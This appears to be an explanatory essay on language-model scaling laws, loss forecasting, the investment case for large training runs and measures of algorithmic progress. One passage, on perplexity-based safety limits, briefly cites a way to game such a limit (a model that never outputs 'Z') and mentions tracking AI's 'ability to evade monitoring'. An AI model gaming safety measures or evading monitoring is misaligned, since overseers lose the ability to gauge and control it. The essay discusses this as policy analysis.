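Marin measured its forecasting error in loss, while Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the 14-fold to 146-fold disagreement in compute. Where the curve of loss against compute is nearly flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute.

The refitted formula from section 6 can convert an error in forecast loss into an amount of compute. With the best split of compute between parameters and data, reducible loss falls as C^−0.178. A run of 10²³ FLOP should reach 2.032 nats, of which only 0.215 is reducible. If the final loss is 1% higher than forecast, the extra 0.020 nats adds 9.5% to the reducible loss. Removing it takes 1.095^(1/0.178), or about 1.7 times the compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP only 0.063 nats remain reducible, so removing a 1% error takes a much larger multiple of the compute.

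| Final loss above the forecast | Compute needed to reach the forecast, starting from 10²³ FLOP | Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 1% | 1.7 times | 4.4 times |
| 2% | 2.6 times | 14 times |
| 5% | 8.8 times | 170 times |

If Delphi's curve has a similar shape, its 0.2% error was equivalent to a compute error of about 11%, which is an excellent forecast. The 1% margin on the mixture-of-experts run could represent a compute error of up to about 70%.

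The flatness of the curve only partly explains Delphi's small error. At about 10²⁴ FLOP, a 14-fold gap in compute corresponds to a gap of roughly 3.5% in loss, and a 146-fold gap to roughly 7%. Both loss gaps are much larger than Delphi's error. But Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for the most extreme curves that still matched the data, and a forecaster who chooses a curve near the middle of the range can still be accurate. Marin's curve predicted the Delphi run well, but the small runs alone did not rule out the other curves.

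Uncertainty about the floor is a bigger problem at large budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their floor estimate at 0.03 nats, which is about a seventh of the reducible loss at 10²³ FLOP but nearly half of it at 10²⁶. A developer at the larger budget could forecast the total loss well and still know little about how much further it can fall.

### The first premise of the investment case

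The investment argument in section 4 began with the premise that loss will stay on the curve at a larger budget. The evidence for that premise is now good for a developer who has already fixed the budget. GPT-3 and Delphi each used hundreds of times the compute of the runs from which their loss was forecast, and each landed close to the forecast.

The premise is much weaker for someone who wants to estimate the cost of reaching a target loss. Even the smallest gap that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, 14-fold, would be a serious problem for a budget. If the middle estimate were $100 million, a 14-fold range would run from about $27 million to $370 million, and the 146-fold range from about $8 million to $1.2 billion.

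A forecast also applies only to the training method used in the small runs. Hall reports that Marin's mixture-of-experts method was in theory 6.7 times as efficient as the earlier Delphi method, but 3.6 times as efficient on the chips Marin used. The Delphi curve could not have predicted these gains, and Marin had to make a separate forecast for the new design. An investor with an accurate forecast for one company's model could therefore still overpay, because a competitor with a better method might reach the same loss at a much lower cost.

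Intermediate runs can reduce the risk of relying on one long extrapolation. Two such runs, at 1% and 10% of the final run's budget, add 11% to the cost. Each extends the range of the data, so the developer can refit the curve and change the plan before spending most of the money.

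## From predicted loss to returns on spending, 2023 to 2026

An accurate loss forecast justifies a large training run only if lower loss brings abilities that people want and that earn back their cost. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had used much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's loss and its skill at one kind of programming problem.

### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

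OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that a training run of GPT-4's size costs too much for extensive tuning by trial and error, so OpenAI developed methods that behaved predictably from small models to large ones. It forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training set. The final loss was close to the forecast.

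The programming forecast used HumanEval, a set of problems that each ask for a short function in the Python language. OpenAI assumed that

−(average of log p) = α/Cᵏ

where p is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are constants to fit. This is a power law, but the success rate itself changes much less evenly. Suppose that the left-hand side halves each time compute grows by some fixed factor. A success rate of 1% then becomes 10% after one such increase, 32% after two, 56% after three and 75% after four.

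OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, and recorded the predictions before training ended. They were accurate for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

This method works only if small models succeed at least occasionally, because otherwise there is no success rate to extrapolate. It therefore can't forecast an ability that small models lack entirely, even though such an ability may be the main reason to pay for a larger model.

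The report also describes a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether someone made a sensible bet given the odds, in cases where the outcome went against those odds. OpenAI's earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, so extrapolation would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI published no forecasts for the exams that attracted most of the attention. The gains over GPT-3.5, the previous model, were uneven:

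| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC, a school exam (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GRE writing, for graduate school applicants (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10, a school mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

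The new model scored in the top tenth of human candidates on the bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in the bottom tenth. A company that wanted a legal assistant got much more from the new model than one that wanted help with essays on novels, and neither could have predicted this from the loss forecast.

### Sudden jumps and unreliable trends

Researchers were already arguing about whether such changes were predictable in principle. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models did little better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If an answer counts only when every part is right, steady progress on the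 parts can look like a sudden jump in the score.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition illustrate this. Accuracy rose from below 1% to 8% and then 80% as the models grew. If each answer had four digits and errors in them were independent, the accuracy per digit would have been below 32%, then 53%, then 95%. That is still fast progress, but a forecaster tracking accuracy per digit could have extrapolated the trend well before the full answers were often correct.

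The reply is more useful to forecasters than to customers, who won't pay for a sum with only three of its four digits correct. A smoother score may help a developer predict when an ability will become useful, but the income from it can still arrive suddenly.

Individual tasks also followed predictable trends less often than the best examples suggested. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Gadre and colleagues had successfully predicted the average error over a group of tasks but found single tasks harder to predict. This favours a company that sells one general model for many purposes over a company that needs a particular skill by a particular date.

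### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast benchmark scores instead of loss. They estimated how high a score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, after the further training that usually follows. They used results for about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 that they tested themselves, most with downloadable weights.

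At each level of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceeded. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these scores, since no score can rise above 100%. Then they checked whether a curve fitted to one period's models still held for models released in the next.

| Test | Best attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% | Less well in the earliest comparison |
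| BBH (hard, varied reasoning tasks) | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% | Yes |
| MATH level 5 (difficult competition problems) | 54% | No, later models did better |
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | Yes |

On the four stable tests, the share of later models above the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 2%. This kind of forecast is more useful to a buyer of compute than a loss forecast because it predicts performance on tasks. But including compute improved the forecast less than one might expect. Across all six tests, the curve missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a forecast that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues also tested each curve only within the range of compute used to fit it, so their results support planning a run of a familiar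 size but provide little evidence about one ten times larger than any before it.

Mathematics fits the investment argument least well. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the best attainable mathematics score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94%. Someone who had paid for a bigger model to get better mathematics would have seen much smaller ones overtake it. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the best attainable score at the same size rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

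Models that had only been pretrained already scored close to the best attainable on the knowledge tests, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. Pretraining loss therefore seems to be a better guide to what a model knows than to how well a developer can later train it to reason.

### How the curves helped to raise money

By 2023 companies were using scaling to justify asking investors for much larger sums. That April, TechCrunch obtained a fundraising document in which Anthropic proposed a model, Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. It would need about 10²⁵ FLOP and a billion dollars of spending over 18 months. The company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years.

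The compute figure was plausible, at about four times what Google had used for PaLM a year earlier. "Ten times more capable" is harder to interpret, because capability has no agreed unit and no scaling law predicts it. By the refitted Chinchilla formula in section 6, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, well divided between parameters and data, would have a loss of about 1.91 nats. That is 5% below GPT-3's 2.01, but the formula does not show whether such a reduction would make a model ten times more capable.

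Anthropic also gave a reason to invest that did not depend on the returns from any single model. It believed that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. If so, an investor might accept a loss on one model to keep the company among the leaders. None of the leaders has since pulled that far ahead of the others. The highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, passed from OpenAI to Google DeepMind in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, and to Anthropic in June 2026.

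Altman made the most general version of the argument in a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*. The first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The second is that the price of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. The third is that the social and economic value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential". Altman concluded there was no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

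If returns are logarithmic, each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying spending by the same factor. If the first step takes ten times the starting resources, the second takes a hundred times and the third a thousand. The measured loss curves fit this description only when progress is measured by the logarithm of the reducible loss. In the refitted formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss, so its logarithm falls in equal steps, but the loss itself falls by less each time. Starting from 10²³ FLOP, three successive tenfold increases lower the loss by 0.072, 0.048 and 0.032 nats.

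Spending on this scale makes sense only if the value it produces also multiplies. The table uses invented numbers to show four generations of a model, each costing ten times as much as the last.

| Cost of the model | Value if it grows fivefold each time | Value if it grows twentyfold each time |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $6 billion |
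| $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $120 billion |
| $100 billion | $37.5 billion | $2.4 trillion |

The first two generations make money in both columns. In the fivefold column, the third loses $2.5 billion and the fourth loses $62.5 billion, so past profits don't guarantee that the next model will be profitable. Altman's "super-exponential" means that the multiple grows from step to step, in which case larger investments become safer. He gives no measurements to support this in the post, but asks readers to imagine a virtual junior software engineer, and then a million of them.

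The second observation, on falling prices, partly weakens the conclusion. Lower prices should attract many more users, but if the price of a given ability falls tenfold in a year, a developer has little time to recover a model's cost before competitors sell the same ability for much less. Some of the value Altman described would then go to customers rather than to whoever paid for the training.

### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

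By the time Altman wrote this, many people thought that spending more on scale no longer brought worthwhile gains. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Altman answered on social media that "there is no wall".

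OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It charged $75 per million input tokens, compared with $2.50 for GPT-4o, its standard model, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within months. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* counts GPT-4.5 as a further tenfold increase in pretraining after GPT-4, and describes little other progress in scaling up pretraining.

Later figures make it easier to see what went wrong. In December 2026 Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

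| Model | Pretraining loss (nats, on OpenAI's code) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and scored ten points higher on capability than GPT-4o, so the better predictor of text was also the better model. But it was a poor investment, because OpenAI had found a way to gain 15 to 22 points without improving the loss. Even a correct forecast of GPT-4.5's loss from the scaling laws would not have shown that there was a better use for the chips.

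### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

That alternative was reinforcement learning. After pretraining, the model attempts problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects where software can check the result, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months the company's gains came from this later training alone. Anthropic, xAI and especially Google still got significant gains from larger pretraining runs over that period.

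Reasoning models also let developers spend more compute at the time of use. They can let a model think for longer, or have it try a problem many times and take the most common answer. In its announcement of o1, OpenAI reported that the model solved 74% of problems on AIME, a difficult US mathematics exam, with one attempt at each, and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts. GPT-4o had solved 12%. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising steadily with the logarithm of the compute used, both for reinforcement learning and for thinking.

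The returns were again logarithmic, but the risk was different. A developer pays for pretraining before it knows whether customers will come. It pays for most thinking time only when someone asks a question, and can charge for it. Sixty-four attempts cost 64 times as much as one, which is far too much to spend on a recipe but might be worth spending on a drug design.

The 2020 and 2022 fits predict only the loss of the pretrained model, so they don't cover gains from reinforcement learning or repeated attempts. Reinforcement learning changes how the model uses its knowledge, and the AIME result with 64 attempts comes from the same parameters as the result with one. Long answers also increase the compute needed to run the model, which is another reason to train a model smaller than the Chinchilla-optimal size.

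Progress sped up while the old curve seemed to be failing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

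### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

Pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026. That November, Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and the evaluation group METR analysed the data for 13 of them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 nats a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At the newer rate, loss falls by 0.15 nats in about a year, which would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate.

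Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, treats the figures as proof that the pessimists of 2024 were wrong, but would like to see them plotted against training compute. The missing compute figures matter a great deal for the investment case because a scaling law relates loss to compute, whereas OpenAI plotted loss against the date. Bigger budgets, better methods or training text that more closely resembles OpenAI's code could explain the faster fall in loss. A test of the 2020 or 2022 curve would have to separate these causes.

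The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the published losses may not correct for this. The test also used little text. The post still treats the acceleration as real. On its reading of the chart, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

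Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common safety limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal is based on the assumption that loss tracks what a model can do, which investors in pretraining also have to assume.

Pachocki supports the link between loss and ability by comparing models at different levels of loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats and GPT-4 about 0.91, an 8% fall that coincided with the improvement on the bar exam. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

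That last statement is a forecast, but it does not name the abilities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Loss levels matched to capabilities afterwards are much weaker evidence than levels announced in advance.

Pachocki also acknowledged that the floor is unknown. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.60 nats, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the reducible loss. If it is 0.30, the same step removes 15%. The cost of the step and the reducible loss left after it could differ greatly between the two cases.

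Kaplan welcomed the data in December but replied that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable. Besides the OpenAI models in the table above, Kaplan pointed to Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Faisal reports that Kaplan concluded that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but no maximum.

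The measure is also easy to manipulate. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. They expect auditors to catch such a crude trick but worry about subtler ones. They still support a limit as one measure among several. Kaplan would rather track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

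Kaplan led the 2020 study that started the case for scale, so he has no obvious reason to understate the importance of loss. But an investor who knows only that a new model will have a lower loss can expect a higher minimum level of capability, and needs other evidence to estimate how far the model will exceed it.

### Spending and revenue

By 2026 the last premise, that abilities earn back what they cost, could be compared with actual sales. That January, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published the company's annualised revenue and computing capacity in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Annualised revenue is the income of a recent period scaled up to a full year, and computing capacity is measured by the electric power it draws.

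| Year | OpenAI's computing capacity | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion |

Friar argued that compute drives the growth, because it leads to better models, which lead to better products and more customers. Revenue per gigawatt stayed at about $10 billion while the business grew tenfold in two years. That is impressive, but it means revenue grew only in proportion to compute. Altman's third observation suggests the ratio should have risen, at least if OpenAI kept much of the value it created. Growth also drives compute, since a company with more customers needs more chips to serve them.

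Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Three years earlier it had hoped to raise $5 billion. It also said that its annualised revenue had reached $14 billion, after growing more than tenfold in each of the previous three years.

At the start of 2026, three companies that build data centres planned capital spending of roughly $500 billion for the year: Amazon about $200 billion, Alphabet $175 to $185 billion, and Meta $115 to $135 billion. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was about 7% of that total. This comparison understates the return on AI spending, because some of the spending was for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, the equipment lasts for years, and AI also earns money through advertising and other companies' products.

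Sceptics have a better calculation in *AI's $600B Question* (2024), by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia. Cahn assumed that sellers of AI services need a gross margin of about half, so revenue must eventually be twice the cost of the data centres. On that assumption, $500 billion of data centres would need $1 trillion of revenue, or $200 billion a year over five years of use. That is nearly six times what the two laboratories were earning in early 2026, and the next year's construction would add to the requirement.

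Optimists point out that if the two companies' combined revenue of $34 billion tripled each year, as OpenAI's had, it would pass $200 billion in about 20 months. A sceptic can accept these figures but doubt that the combined revenue will triple each year, because customers would need to find enough work for the models to spend $200 billion a year on them, even as the price per task keeps falling.

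## Whether forecasts or ideas set the pace

Compute, spending and the supply of training text all grew quickly between 2017 and 2026 while methods improved, so it is hard to say which of them made language models better so fast. One view is that reliable forecasts set the pace, because they let companies spend money on larger models with reason to expect better results. Another is that new ideas did, because extra compute would have improved the models little without them. A sceptic of both views could argue that larger models would have arrived anyway, because chips were getting cheaper and technology companies had money to spend.

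### Progress as a purchase

Sutskever argued that forecasts had set the pace in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said researchers used to tinker and hope for interesting results, until the scaling laws and GPT-3 persuaded everyone that a known recipe of compute, data and a large network would reliably give a better model. Companies loved this, he said, because it was "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". The alternative was to tell researchers to come up with something, without knowing what they would find.

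Scaling was a low-risk way to reduce the loss, but not necessarily to earn a return. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and was still a poor investment. But the account does fit OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3, when the loss curve looked more promising than the benchmark trends.

Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks the field is now returning to research with much bigger computers. Sutskever admits the dates are approximate. The compute used in the largest training runs was already doubling every few months during the age of research, and both Chinchilla and reasoning models came during the age of scaling.

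In the interview, Sutskever also described a drawback of reliable forecasts. Scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", he said, and everyone started doing the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. A company that can predict the return on one kind of spending has less reason to fund work whose return nobody can estimate. Sutskever has an interest in this argument. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest competitors, so it needs good ideas to matter more than the biggest computers.

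Sutskever doubted that a hundred times more compute would transform everything. Some people took this to mean that scaling had stopped working. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that something important would still be missing. Cotra and Denain then found that OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026. This counts against the view that pretraining was finished. It is less clear whether it counts against Sutskever's view, since research as well as compute could have contributed to the faster fall.

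### What has to work before a curve appears

A bigger model is better only if several other things already work. The training objective must reward real improvement at every size. Predicting the next token does, because a model can lower its loss on new text only by predicting better. The training text must be varied enough that there is always some rarer pattern left to learn. The network's design must keep signals from fading or exploding as they pass through dozens of layers. The optimiser must stay stable as the model grows, and the software must keep thousands of chips working on one model.

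If any of these fails, a researcher who tries a larger model may see little or no gain and conclude that size does not help. Some faults also don't show up in small tests. If a bug leaks a trace of the next token into the input, a small model may not be able to use it, while a large one learns to rely on it and then fails when the leak is gone.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that it was nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler optimiser than Adam, in batches larger than 128. But they cite later work in which the right settings nearly closed the gap with Adam, so it can take years to learn whether a method is inferior or just needs better settings.

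This need for several working parts helps explain why nobody published the OpenAI curves soon after the transformer appeared in 2017. But power laws did not depend on the transformer, since Hestness and colleagues had already measured them on earlier designs. Better ideas lowered the curves or made them steeper.

Sutskever pointed out that such ideas have needed little compute. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, used two GPUs. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which Sutskever estimated was equivalent to about two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became famous only as people confirmed its value with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

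So even an idea that took few resources to come up with can need a lot of compute to test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some methods would do worse in small tests and better in large ones. Scaling laws help laboratories to choose between ideas as well as to justify spending, because a laboratory can reduce both risks by training each candidate at several sizes and comparing the fitted lines, as Banko and Brill's results suggested in 2001.

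Chinchilla is hard to classify as an advance in either forecasting or ideas. DeepMind got a better model from almost the same compute by changing the training plan, which was a research success. But the new plan was itself a forecast, fitted to small runs. Most attempts to measure algorithmic progress count the change as a better method, so part of the progress they attribute to ideas came from correcting an earlier forecast.

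### Measuring progress in methods

Researchers usually measure such progress by how much less compute a later method needs for the same result. A method that needs half as much doubles effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this from published results. They collected the perplexities of more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, and had enough information to use 231. They then added the date to the Chinchilla formula:

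L = (A/Nᵅ) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/Dᵝ) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b describe how fast the two parts of the loss shrink over time when model size and the amount of training text stay the same. The formula leaves out the floor, which could not be estimated reliably from the data. In effect, if two models have the same size and the same amount of training text, the formula treats the later one's lower loss as the result of better methods.

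"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" tested about 90 versions of a formula for predicting a model's loss and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A rate close to this compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Over the same years, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold, so scale contributed more than algorithmic progress.

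A second calculation adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one lowers perplexity. Scale accounts for 60% to 95% of the improvement by this measure. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, for example, larger models and more text account for about 93%.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, though the interval runs from 3.3 to 46. They estimated that switching from the 2020 to the 2022 allocation rule reduced it by a factor of 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for one on the scale of PaLM. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold reduction is 14% of the total 22,000-fold gain, or about 17 months of progress at the average rate.

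No pair of models in their data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. They also could not tell whether gains came from better text or from better use of the same text, and they assumed that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues dropped that last assumption and trained small transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Kaplan and colleagues had also tested. They removed later improvements from the transformer to measure how much compute each saved, and most saved less than half. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain on a small model. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

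The comparison with LSTMs gave a different picture at larger sizes. To match a transformer's performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. The transformer's loss was falling along a steeper line. If the reducible loss falls as C⁻ᵃ for the old design and C⁻ᵇ for the new one, with b greater than a, then matching a new model trained with compute C takes an old one with compute proportional to C^(b/a). The saving is the ratio of the two, so it grows as

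C^(b/a − 1)

It therefore rises whenever budgets rise, even if nobody invents anything.

Extending the lines to the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives these savings:

| Change | Saving in compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with the 2020 allocation | 352-fold | 72% |
| From the 2020 to the 2022 allocation | 3.7-fold | 16% |
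| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

On this account, a decade of apparently steady progress came mostly from one new design, one corrected rule, and the growing compute budgets that increased the benefit of both. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold. Hardware would improve more than that, 32-fold, over ten years if chips doubled in power every two years, as Moore's law describes.

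The figure for the corrected rule assumes that every developer had followed the 2020 advice. Not all of them had, so the models they actually trained had lower excess compute factors, from 1.6 to 2.9. The figure for the transformer is even less certain. The largest LSTM tested had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the estimate extrapolates by about five orders of magnitude from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot, and tuning LSTMs as thoroughly as people have tuned transformers might produce a better exponent.

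The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of sparse transformer every year with a growing budget. The developer's methods improve by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all against ordinary transformers, because the sparse transformer's advantage over those stays at about twofold. An investor who sees a fast rate of algorithmic progress should ask which baseline was used.

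### Why later estimates are higher

Newer estimates use test scores instead of loss. This is difficult because models soon score close to the maximum on most tests, and models from different years rarely have scores on the same ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by placing models and tests on one scale of ability and difficulty, so that two models with no test in common can be compared through others. Combining the scale with the models' training compute gives an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year. The interval runs from twofold to 50-fold, depending on the family of models.

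*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI, estimates this progress at 16-fold to 60-fold per year for 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that reached each level of ability with less training compute than any before them. Such a model often comes after a stronger one and can learn from its output, a method called distillation. The calculation counts only the compute used to train the later model, not the stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. This kind of progress helps companies that are behind much more than it helps the leader.

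Better text explains another part of the gain. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Patel and Han, compares model designs and training texts from 2019 with newer ones. The old text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The new text came from scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by software trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Most of the gain came from the text, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered much less.

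Estimates that agree may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three rates that imply halving times of six to eight months and argues that the match is a coincidence. Two of the rates concern the compute needed for training, and the third concerns the cost of running a model.

Epoch AI weighed most of this evidence, and its best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The table converts the main estimates into shares, assuming that training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the long-run rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models.

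| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly saving in compute | Share of growth in effective compute due to methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 34% |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of published models | 2.7-fold | 41% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many tests | 6-fold | 56% |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on several estimates | 10-fold | 62% |
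| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level of ability | 16-fold to 60-fold | 66% to 74% |

The last column depends as much on how fast compute grows as on how fast methods improve. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest Llama 3 model two years earlier. If frontier training compute rose only from Meta's figure to 10²⁶ FLOP over those two years, it grew about 1.6-fold a year. If methods and data added a sixfold gain each year, their share would be 79%, which agrees with the rough guess of 60% or 80% in *My picture of the present in AI*.

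Kaplan's statement therefore does not contradict Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023, after a decade in which budgets grew enormously. Kaplan also says that the public had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models, so anyone who relied on those outside estimates would have credited compute with gains that came from better methods.

Compute matters even with the shift towards methods. Kaplan still thinks it may be the most important resource for AI research, since laboratories need it to try out ideas. Pachocki argues that most of the varied techniques in modern AI use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

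### Would money have been enough?

The order of events is the strongest evidence against the view that forecasts set the pace. Microsoft agreed to invest its first billion dollars six months before OpenAI published a scaling curve, and the largest language models grew 170-fold in the two years before GPT-3.

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in compute. Moore's law gives roughly a 32-fold gain in a decade, while the compute in training runs grew a million-fold in nine years. Chips designed for AI improved faster than Moore's law, but most of the increase came from developers deciding to buy more of them and run them for longer.

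By Gwern's comparison, DeepMind used about half as much compute on its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017 as was later used on GPT-3. Google and DeepMind could therefore have afforded a language model not far short of GPT-3 soon after Google's researchers published the transformer. They had the chips and the design, but not yet a good reason to think the result would justify the expense.

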